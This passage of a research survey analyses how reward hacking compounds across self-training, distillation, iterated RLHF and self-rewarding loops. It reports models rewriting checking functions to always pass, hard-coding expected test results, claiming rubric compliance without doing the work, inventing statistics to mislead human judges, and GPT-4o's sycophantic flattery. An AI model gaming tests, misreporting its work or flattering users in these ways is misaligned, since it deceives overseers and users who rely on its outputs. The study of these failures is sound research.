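| 1,000 | 1 | 0% | 1,016 | 984 | 51% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 450 | 1,417 | 24% |

Developers limit the number of outputs kept per prompt so that easy problems don't crowd out the rest. But the limit discards mostly correct outputs, because easy prompts have far more accepted outputs than it allows. Keeping one output per prompt instead of all of them makes the odds of a hack among the kept outputs about twenty times higher. Drawing more samples, a natural response to hard problems, also raises the hacked share here, because the model never solves the hard prompts and only gets more chances to find a hack. If it solved them even 1% of the time, the hacked share would fall from 40% to 24%.

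With one output per prompt, this mechanism alone can raise the share of hacked examples only to about half, which happens when every hard prompt results in a hack. The share can rise further if the model also learns to hack on easy prompts, for instance by using print statements like those of Wu and Tang's models.

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which there were few correct outputs to compete with the hacked ones. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Each task included a PyTorch reference implementation. A correct kernel earned 0.3 points plus its speed relative to the reference, and an incorrect one earned nothing. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference, wrapped it in an error handler or inherited its method, all of which produced the right output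 without a new kernel. According to the researchers, the model could not write correct kernels, so the hacked ones were "likely the only ones receiving positive reward".

The training algorithm, GRPO, made the imbalance worse. It subtracts a group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of 16 kernels for a task is a hack and the other 15 score zero. The hack's normalised reward is √15, or about 3.9, no matter how few points it received. If eight of the 16 kernels were correct and got equal scores, and the other eight scored zero, each correct kernel would get a normalised reward of only 1. A lone hack on a hard task therefore pushes the weights almost four times as strongly as a correct kernel on a task that the model solves half the time.

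Baronio and colleagues switched to a model with 32 billion parameters, which could solve more of the tasks without hacking. This reduced the problem, but the model still hacked on tasks that called for combining several operations into one kernel. It combined the simple operations and left the expensive ones, such as convolutions, in PyTorch. The researchers still had to fix the verifier, so they gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators.

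More rounds of self-training are unlikely to supply the missing honest solutions. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examined problems that an untrained model rarely or never solved. It found that rejection sampling on the model's own outputs significantly improved performance on at most two of them, while training with an external teacher did so on 8 to 11. On problems that the untrained model had never solved in 1,408 attempts, no self-trained model got more than one attempt in 128 right. If a verifier accepts hacks on such problems, the training data may contain hacks but no honest solutions to them for many rounds.

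### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer also accepts solutions in which two mistakes cancel out. Researchers call these false positives. They can occur without any attempt to cheat, but they earn the reward without the sound reasoning the developers wanted. The next model trains on them too.

STaR, an early self-training method, showed the model the correct answer to each problem it failed to solve and asked for a solution leading to that answer. This step, called rationalisation, supplies training examples for problems that are too hard for the model, but a model that has seen the answer can reach it through unsound reasoning. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues saw rationalisation cause a "substantial increase in false positive solutions", so they left it out of ReST-EM.

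False positives also increase when developers choose harder problems. Koh and colleagues observed that over ten rounds of STaR on a set of science questions, the model trained on easy questions 10 to 13 times each and on hard ones only once or twice. They tried favouring the less-used questions, then had GPT-4o judge the reasoning in 100 accepted solutions per method. The rate of false positives rose by an average of 9% across four datasets, so their final method mixes in easier questions while the model is weak. The increase supports the hard-prompt example, but it is much smaller than in that example, where no honest solutions existed.

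*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) tracked false positives over five rounds of training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school math problems, and each round continued training the model from the previous one. Zhang compared keeping every solution with the right answer to keeping only those that also passed checks on arithmetic, consistency between steps, and basic constraints such as whole numbers of people. In the first round, 46,836 solutions had the right answer, and about 34% of these failed the stricter checks.

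With answer-only filtering, the proportion of right-answer solutions that passed the checks stayed flat or fell slightly. The arithmetic failure rate, for instance, barely changed, going from about 16% in the first round to 15.3% in the fifth. Test accuracy rose from 80.5% to 86.6% by the third round, then fell to 85.8%. With the stricter rule, test accuracy reached 91.0% and arithmetic failures fell to 9.1%.

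These false positives persisted without taking over. The odds model predicts this if faulty solutions pass about as often as sound ones, meaning a is close to 1. The 34% figure is approximate because the checks rely on simple pattern matching. They pass solutions whose arithmetic they can't parse, and they can flag a legitimate change in a quantity as a contradiction. But the same checks were used in every round, so the lack of a decline under answer-only filtering is more informative than the exact level.

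A filter can also favour errors over correct material. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) studies R-Zero, which trains a model on questions the system generates itself. R-Zero keeps a question if between 30% and 80% of the model's answers agree with the majority answer, a rule meant to select questions of suitable difficulty. The researchers sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds and had a stronger model judge whether they were valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Of the round-five questions that passed R-Zero's filter, only 27.6% were valid.

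The filter therefore raised the odds of an invalid question from about 1.5 to 2.6, a factor of 1.7, in a single pass. This is plausibly because the model gives conflicting answers to ambiguous questions, which makes them look suitably difficult. Training on a repaired version of the dataset gave an average score of 49.9 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.5 for the original. Although these errors are in questions rather than answers, they show how a filter can make training data worse. Zhang's filter did not keep faulty solutions at a higher rate than sound ones, and their share stayed roughly constant.

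### From 1.2% of the examples to most of the outputs

Developers can also fine-tune a weaker student model on a stronger teacher model's solutions to hard problems. The student then risks learning the teacher's hacks. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment in *Countdown-Code* where they could count those hacks exactly.

The task is the arithmetic game Countdown. The model gets several numbers and a target, and has to write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. For example, the numbers might be 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target 57. The problem comes as two Python files. One contains the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, and the other contains a function that checks the solution. The model has to return both files and may change either.

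The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test file accepts the solution. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. A program can check this against the original numbers and target. The model can hack the proxy reward by changing the target or the numbers, or by rewriting the checking function so that it always returns "True".

The teacher model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 solutions. As in the hard-prompt example, it sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct expression. The researchers followed common practice and kept every solution that earned the proxy reward. Of the 15,599 solutions they kept, about 1.2%, or fewer than 200, were hacks. The researchers had not asked the teacher to cheat or added hacks on purpose.

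Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight student models with reinforcement learning alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six improved at the game despite the flawed reward. The researchers then fine-tuned these six on the teacher's examples before running the same kind of reinforcement learning.

After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. But during reinforcement learning, some began to exploit the test within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80 to 90%. As their hacking increased, they solved fewer problems honestly, so the hacks replaced solutions the models had been able to find.

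A test after fine-tuning would have missed most of the danger because reinforcement learning can amplify hacks that occur only occasionally. The researchers drew eight outputs per problem with a batch size of 32. A student that hacks 1% of the time would produce two or three hacks in a batch of 32 problems, enough for the algorithm to reinforce. A model not trained on the teacher's examples might not produce any for a long time.

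Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate, however, stayed near zero throughout, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain why these models hacked less, but they did not isolate a cause. Size alone does not explain it, since Llama-3.1-8B is about as large as the two models that hacked most.

### How much contamination matters

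To test whether the small models had been trained on too few hacks, the researchers trained three models with about 3 billion parameters each on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. They replaced correct examples with hacked ones, so the size of the set and the amount of training stayed the same.

All three models began hacking earlier at proportions of 10% and 20% than at 5%. The proportion's effect on the final hacking rate varied by model. Llama-3.2-3B ended near 80% in all three conditions. With the 5% proportion, Qwen2.5-3B ended at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, while both ended at roughly 45 to 52% with the larger proportions.

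Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% after training on nearly 200 hacks among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80% after training on 100 hacks among 2,000. The larger dataset had a lower concentration of hacks but also more correct examples, so the comparison does not show whether the lower concentration or the extra practice at solving the task protected the model. Earlier research on deliberate data poisoning had found that a nearly constant number of bad examples was enough to poison a model at any dataset size. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that their much smaller models need a higher concentration.

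The researchers also tested whether the 1.2% of examples that were hacks led to hacking during reinforcement learning. They removed all of them, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest and ran the same reinforcement learning. The hacking rate stayed near zero, and the true reward rose to about 0.78, the highest of any condition. Because the model could still have exploited the flawed test, this is strong evidence that the hacked examples contributed to the hacking in that model. Removing hacks requires a way to recognise them, which many real tasks, unlike Countdown, do not provide.

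### What the student learned from the hacks

The examples influenced how the student cheated as well as how often. In nearly all of its hacks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the checking function, as the teacher had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, never touched the test file and instead changed the target to a number it could reach. When the target was 57, the 7B model made the checking function accept everything, while the 3B model set the target to 175 and supplied an expression equal to 175. The models differ in size, so this comparison does not prove that the examples alone determined the method.

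The researchers also tested the models on HumanEval, using a monitoring model to identify cheating among solutions that passed the visible tests. Cheating by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards, and cheating by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% to 41%. The models typically cheated by writing the expected test results into the program. They had apparently learned to look for ways to pass a test, in addition to the particular trick that worked in Countdown. The monitor's labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators, so these rates are less certain than the ones in Countdown.

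Countdown-Code covers a single hand-over from teacher to student, followed by reinforcement learning. No further model trained on the student's outputs. When Khalifa and colleagues sampled from the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the usual level of randomness, 85% of its outputs were hacks. If developers filtered these outputs by the same proxy reward and trained another model on them, hacks would make up at least 85% of the new training set, compared with 1.2% of the first.

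### Claims of success in written answers

Training one model on another's outputs can also go wrong when the task has no exact test. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained models to answer science questions that came with rubrics (lists of weighted criteria). A teacher model saw the rubric and wrote answers designed to score highly. The student model trained on these answers without seeing the rubric. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which another language model judged whether each answer met the criteria.

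The student increasingly wrote that its answers met the requirements instead of meeting them. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it described a complete derivation and wrote that the answer was factual, was at least 7,000 words long, and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this answer full marks and gave 0.65 to a competing model that wrote out actual formulas.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of the student's responses. The same judge then regraded the responses with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text. The average score over all responses fell from 0.83 to 0.40, so about half of the original score had come from the judge giving credit for unsupported claims.

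Wang and colleagues compared this student with one that had never trained on complete teacher answers. The second student wrote its own responses, and the teacher supplied next-word probabilities at each point. After the same reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of the second student's responses, and regrading barely changed its score. They suggest that the teacher's answers contained claims of compliance alongside real content, and that the first student learned to make these claims before the judge began to reward them. This explanation is plausible but less well established than the corresponding step in Countdown-Code, where removing the hacks from the examples prevented the later hacking.

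Changing the teacher's instructions did not solve the problem. In another run, the researchers asked the teacher for a complete answer without telling it to maximise the score. The student learned to write outlines of answers, with instructions such as "provide a quantitative example" in place of the example itself. Regrading lowered its average score from 0.68 to 0.36.

By the end of the first run, the judge gave full marks to all eight responses for 41.2% of the prompts. On those prompts, a real derivation could no longer score higher on the rubric than a claim to have written one.

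## Hacked outputs in preference data and the retraining of reward models

Rejection sampling often keeps the same scorer from round to round while the model learns to exploit it. Iterated RLHF replaces the scorer each round with a reward model trained on new labels, which can correct a hack if the labellers recognise it.

### The loop

In each round, the latest policy writes pairs of answers, and a person or another model chooses the better answer in each pair. Developers train a reward model on these choices and optimise a policy against it, and that policy writes the pairs for the next round. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes RLHF as an ongoing process because developers keep updating the preference data, the prompts and the reward models.

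Under the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons, answer A beats answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B). An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88% of the time.

Preference labels record which answer won but not why, so training the reward model on them raises its scores for whatever set the winner apart from the loser, which may include a hack.

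*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimisation to the policy moving away from the answers the reward model was trained on. According to its analysis, even unlimited labels on the starting model's answers would not generally lead to the best policy. The paper's remedy adjusts the reward model to the current policy without collecting new labels, which iterated RLHF requires.

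### Overoptimisation in a single round

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised against a reward model that is never retrained. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a simulated setup that others later adopted. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, served as the true reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked its scores from both that model and the gold model.

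The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here β measures how quickly the gains erode and is unrelated to the KL penalty that is also written β. Larger reward models had a smaller β. For best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of n answers, the curve was d(α − βd). The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

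The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level where log d = α/β. At that second point, the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak, whatever the values of α and β. A developer who sees only the proxy score cannot tell when training has passed either point.

In these experiments, a KL penalty made the policy stop earlier along the curve but did not improve the curve itself. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

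Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of retraining. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds, and each new reward model has the same α and β as the first. A round then covers a distance of d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

d(α − β log d + β log k),

so retraining adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, from two to three 0.41βd, and from three to four 0.29βd. They left it to others to test this prediction.

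### Four rounds with a reliable labeller

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) presents the first systematic experiments on overoptimisation over several rounds. The experiments used instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels.

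In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They set the KL penalty to 0.0001, which left the policy free to move far from the reference policy. Every 300 steps, they compared the proxy and gold scores on 2,000 held-out instructions. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and one with four.

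In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances in every set-up that restarted the policy from the supervised model each round. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, so the reward model was becoming harder to exploit. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round. Every method still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth, with the proxy and gold scores diverging when the policy moved far enough.

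The slowing gains resemble the logarithmic growth that Gao and colleagues predicted, but they do not confirm the prediction. Gao and colleagues assumed that each round continues from where the last one stopped, whereas in the best of Wolf and colleagues' set-ups, every round began again from the supervised model.

The researchers compared training each reward model on the latest 1,000 preference pairs, on a sample of the same size from all rounds, and on all the pairs collected so far. Using all the pairs worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest pairs alone.

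This comparison suggests that most of the benefit of pooling came from the larger amount of data, which had grown to 4,000 pairs by the fourth round. Old pairs could also help because they contain hacks that the latest policy no longer produces, and a reward model that never sees these hacks might start overrating them again. But the sample also contained old pairs and gained little from them. Nobody can yet calculate how much benefit to expect from more data. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, Gao and colleagues varied the size of the preference dataset but found no explicit law for its effect.

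Wolf and colleagues also tried combining reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, averaging their weights or taking the lowest score. With 70 million parameters per model, averaging scores or weights did not clearly improve on using the latest model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results of pooling the data.

### Restarting or continuing the policy

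Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round was the most robust choice. A policy that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. With data sampled in the same way, a policy that was restarted each time improved in every round.

As a compromise, the researchers started each round from weights between the previous round's initial and final weights. This improved the average gold score from round to round, particularly with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. Starting from a changed policy also means that the KL penalty measures distance from a different policy each round.

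The continued policy failed to recover after long optimisation had reduced its entropy, a measure of how much its answers vary. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that a policy still produces. The very long rounds probably contributed too. Gao and colleagues' prediction depends on each round stopping after a short distance, but these rounds ran for 6,000 steps with almost no KL penalty, which gave the policy ample time to exploit its reward model before the next labels arrived.

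A restarted policy also loses whatever the old one had learned legitimately. These experiments still support Meta's choice to restart every Llama 2 version, but they used a 410-million-parameter policy and no real annotators.

### Why retraining can correct a hack

Suppose a supervised model hacks in one answer out of a thousand. A round of 1,000 pairs then contains about two hacks, so the labels hardly affect how the reward model scores hacks. If the reward model scores them too highly, reinforcement learning makes them common. The next 1,000 pairs may include hundreds of comparisons between a hack and a correct answer. The labellers' opinion of the hack then largely determines how the next reward model scores it, and if they recognise the hack, that model will score it below a correct answer.

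The Bradley-Terry formula shows how much depends on the labellers. If they prefer the hack in a fraction f of these comparisons, a reward model that fits the labels exactly gives it a lead of log(f/(1 − f)) over the correct answer. This lead is negative when f is below one half. At the maximum of the RLHF objective, a lead of r multiplies the odds of a hack by e^(r/β), where β is again the KL penalty. The hacks' advantage in the odds model is therefore

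a = (f/(1 − f))^(1/β). With β = 0.1, labellers who prefer the hack 45% of the time divide its odds by 7.4. Labellers who prefer it 55% of the time multiply them by 7.4. Strong optimisation turns a slight preference into a large change in either direction. Real runs stop short of the maximum, and real reward models also generalise from other answers, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

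Restarting each round from the supervised model limits the damage when the labellers are wrong. If hacks make up 1% of that model's answers and have an advantage of 7.4, they make up 7% at the end of each round, as long as the labels have the same bias. If each round instead continues from the last and measures its KL penalty from there, the advantages multiply, and hacks reach about 80% after three rounds.

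Pairs also become less informative once most of the policy's answers are hacks. If a fraction q of the answers are hacks, a random pair contains one hack and one correct answer with probability 2q(1 − q). This is 50% when half the answers are hacks but only 2% when 99% are. In 1,000 pairs, labellers would then have about 20 chances to mark the hack down. In almost all the others, they would be choosing between two hacks, and they cannot use a Bradley-Terry label to record that both are bad.

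### Sound labels and a weak reward model

Even if the labeller is always right, retraining can fail when the reward model cannot keep up with the policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) divides the reward model's score into the true value of an answer and an error. Optimisation raises the sum, so the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. New labels correct the error on those answers, but by then the policy may have moved on to other overrated ones. The researchers call the lasting failure of this process alignment collapse.

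They analyse the loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting the policy's outputs. An optimiser that took this response into account would maximise

r(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩.

The first term is the current reward. In the second, I(x, y) describes how the reward model's parameters would shift if the output had slightly more weight in its training data. ḡ is the direction of shift that would most increase the policy's average reward. Their product is the gain or loss in future reward from producing the output now. In a simplified version of the second term, an output loses reward in proportion to how much the reward model overrates it compared with the labels. Standard algorithms such as PPO omit the second term and optimize only the current reward. Adding it would not help against a hack that the labellers also overrate, because the labels would match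 the inflated score.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation without language. The policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space where the true value had a single sharp peak. The reward model, a neural network with two layers of 32 units, learned from the true values of the 50 most recent points. Over 4,000 iterations, the standard policy approached the peak and then drifted away from it.

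Two changes largely prevented the drift. Enlarging the layers to 256 units gave the reward model enough capacity to represent the peak, and keeping every earlier point also let the policy approach the peak. Extending the memory from 50 points to 500 did not reliably help. The simulation is far simpler than language-model training, but its results agree with Wolf and colleagues' experiments, in which larger reward models and pooled data also helped.

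The researchers also trained a language model with one billion parameters for 500 iterations, using a frozen copy of the model as the labeller. They compared standard training with two versions of their correction on 817 questions that test truthfulness. The version that calculated the correction from the labeller's preferences, which would be impractical with human labellers, won 440 comparisons and lost 256. The version that estimated the correction from changes in the reward model won 242, lost 201 and tied 374. These results favour the correction, but the researchers did not compare the trained models with the starting model, so the results do not establish that standard training had made the model worse.

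### Labellers who miss the errors

A gold reward model applies the same standard in every round, but human labellers may become less accurate as the policy learns what persuades them. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their simulation, which measures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels but not between the labels and what people want.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people on two tasks. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote solutions to programming problems. The researchers knew the correct results but did not use them as the reward.

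The reading experiments used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. The programming experiments rewarded solutions that passed the two easiest unit tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. This reward agreed with human judgements almost as well as people agreed with each other.

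The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. The judges did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
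| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved more of the outputs after RLHF, although correctness hardly improved. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase there does not come from a change in which questions the model failed. The judges also spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

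The models had become more convincing in ways that suited how the judges checked answers. In the reading task, they invented statistics, chose quotations that supported the wrong answer, and contradicted themselves less often. In programming, some wrong solutions passed all the tests the judges wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The programs also had fewer helper functions and a more complicated structure, which made them harder to check by reading. Models trained with actual correctness as the reward misled people far less often.

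Wen and colleagues ran a single round and did not retrain a reward model on the new judgements, but a simple calculation suggests what another round might add. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong and people approve 80% of the correct ones. With the acceptance rates in the table's first row, wrong answers would make up 34% of approved answers before RLHF and 45% afterwards. A reward model trained on the later judgements would therefore learn from more errors than the first one did. With a gold labeller, by contrast, the new labels exposed the errors.

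Judges with more time or better tools might not have been misled. The models were small by current standards, and newer ones may be more accurate or more persuasive. But the experiment did not rely on a planted flaw, and one of the reward models was trained on widely used preference data.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

User ratings can contain a similar error, because people may like answers that do not help them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

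In an account published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model had done well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

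An agreeable answer that earns a thumbs-up without helping fits the definition of a hack. More ratings of the same kind would not have corrected the problem, because the users giving the ratings were the ones being flattered. In the formula for a hack's advantage, f would have stayed above one half however many users voted. OpenAI ended the problem by withdrawing the model. The case covers one update that combined several changes, and the diagnosis is OpenAI's own, so it cannot show how sycophancy would have developed over further rounds.

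### Five rounds with a flaw that comes with good answers

Labellers can also spread a flaw without preferring it, if the better answers happen to contain it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested this over five rounds of RLHF in *Alignment Tampering*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write two kinds of answers to prompts containing the words "can you". The good answers repeatedly mentioned "AI", whether or not it was relevant. The bad ones did not mention it and told the user to do something harmful.

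The good answers do the task, so they are not hacks in the strict sense. But a hack can also appear alongside real improvements, and it would then be just as hard to separate the two using preference labels.

The researchers generated four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers formed a pair. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41.2% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. The corresponding figures for human annotators were similar, at 36.1% and 1.3%.

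Among pairs of otherwise similar answers, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without "AI" higher in 79.4% of cases, but the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs. PPO then raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100%, and the answers also improved.

For each further round, Hahm and colleagues used the best policy from the previous round to collect pairs for 2,560 new prompts, added them to the earlier pairs and trained a new reward model. They then restarted the policy from the initial model. This is close to the set-up that had worked best for Wolf and colleagues. The keyword spread as quickly as before in rounds two and three and more slowly in round four. In round five, the researchers saw much less of it.

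| Which answers in a pair mention AI | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.1% | 49.7% | 64.5% |
| Only the preferred answer | 41.2% | 22.5% | 16.9% |
| Only the rejected answer | 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Neither | 55.6% | 27.8% | 18.6% |

In every round, when only one of the two answers mentioned AI, that answer won more than 99% of the time. The pooled data grew from 5,120 pairs to 15,360, but the percentages imply that only about six pairs counted against the keyword at the start and about six at the end.

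The keyword became rarer in round five because the new preference pairs diluted the evidence for it. By then the policy mentioned AI in almost every answer, so most new pairs had the keyword on both sides and didn't train the reward model to favour it. The policy's answers also improved more slowly in that round, because most of the evidence for the keyword was also evidence for good answers. Developers who saw only that the keyword had become rarer might wrongly conclude that the labellers had rejected it.

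The effect depended on how much better the answers with the keyword were than those without it. When the researchers made the two about equally good, picking the best of 16 answers no longer made the keyword more frequent. When the answers with the keyword were only slightly better, its frequency rose from 11.0% to 33.2%. The keyword also became more frequent when four external reward models picked the answers. All four scored answers with the keyword lower than otherwise similar answers without it, but they still selected it because the policy's better answers contained it.

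Hahm and colleagues created this link between quality and keyword deliberately, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces similar links. A labeller independent of the policy did not break the link, so there is little reason to expect a model that labels its own outputs to do so.

They also tested whether preference data alone could pass the keyword to models that don't write better answers when they mention AI. They trained reward models on the first round's pairs and used them to optimise two such models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The share of answers with the keyword rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. These increases are much smaller than in the original model, but the two models had never trained directly on its answers.

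The data did not need to contain many such pairs. In another test, the researchers mixed them into an ordinary preference dataset, trained a reward model on the mix, and used it to pick the best of several answers from the original policy. The keyword spread about as much when these pairs made up 5% of the dataset as it did with the full set from the first round. In a dataset of 5,000 comparisons, that would be 250 pairs, all correctly labeled.

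## When the model's own judgements supply the reward

In iterated RLHF, new labels can correct a hack because they come from outside the policy. Self-rewarding training removes this outside check. A single model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them, and trains on its own rankings, usually with DPO. If it overrates long answers, its training pairs will favour them, and the model that learns from those pairs will also be the judge in the next round.

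### One model as writer and judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of graded answers. A model had produced the grades, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers as human annotators had. They added no further human rankings to the training data, though they used another model, Claude 2, to help decide when to stop training.

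In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded each answer three times, giving up to five points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a preference pair. The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs, and the second used 6,942.

The model improved on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. It also seemed to become a better judge, since it agreed with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs of answers, up from 78.7%. But people had written those answers, so the test could not show whether the model was getting better or worse at grading its own, which changed every round. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and left open whether reward hacking could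 occur in this set-up.

### Frozen and changing judges

In the odds model, it matters whether the judge changes because a hack's advantage, a, can stay the same from round to round when the judge is frozen. If a = 2, hacks that start at 1% of accepted outputs become the majority in round seven.

Suppose instead that the judge is trained on its own verdicts, and that its bias, measured as log a, grows by half each round. The advantage is then 2 in the first round, 2.8 in the second, 4.8 in the third and 10.4 in the fourth. The share of hacks rises from 21% to 74% in round four. If new training halves the bias each round, the combined advantage never exceeds 4, and the share of hacks stays below 4%.

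A self-rewarding model may become a better judge as its general skills improve, which is what Yuan and colleagues hoped, but it may also become a worse one by training on its own mistakes.

### Growth in answer length

The best-measured drift is towards longer answers. On AlpacaEval, the average answer from Yuan and colleagues' model grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 after one round of self-rewarding and 2,552 after two. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains how such growth compounds. DPO reinforces the long answers that the judge preferred, so the next model writes longer answers, and the judge again prefers the longest of them.

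Length can grow in the same way under a frozen judge. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds with ordinary DPO and an external reward model that never changed. The average answer grew from 1,376 characters to about 5,600, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. The judge's fixed preference for length was enough to cause this growth, because every round gave it longer answers to choose from.

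AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. Its developers calculate this with a regression that predicts GPT-4's choices from the models, the prompt and the difference in length.

| Training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard score | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
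| One round of DPO | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no length penalty | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, length penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

Without a penalty, the model beat GPT-4 in 57.6% of comparisons, but correcting for length lowers this to 45.5%. The additional rounds also reduced its scores on the Arena-Hard and MT-Bench benchmarks. Even so, its length-controlled win rate was much higher after three rounds than after one, so the model had probably improved in other ways as its answers got longer.

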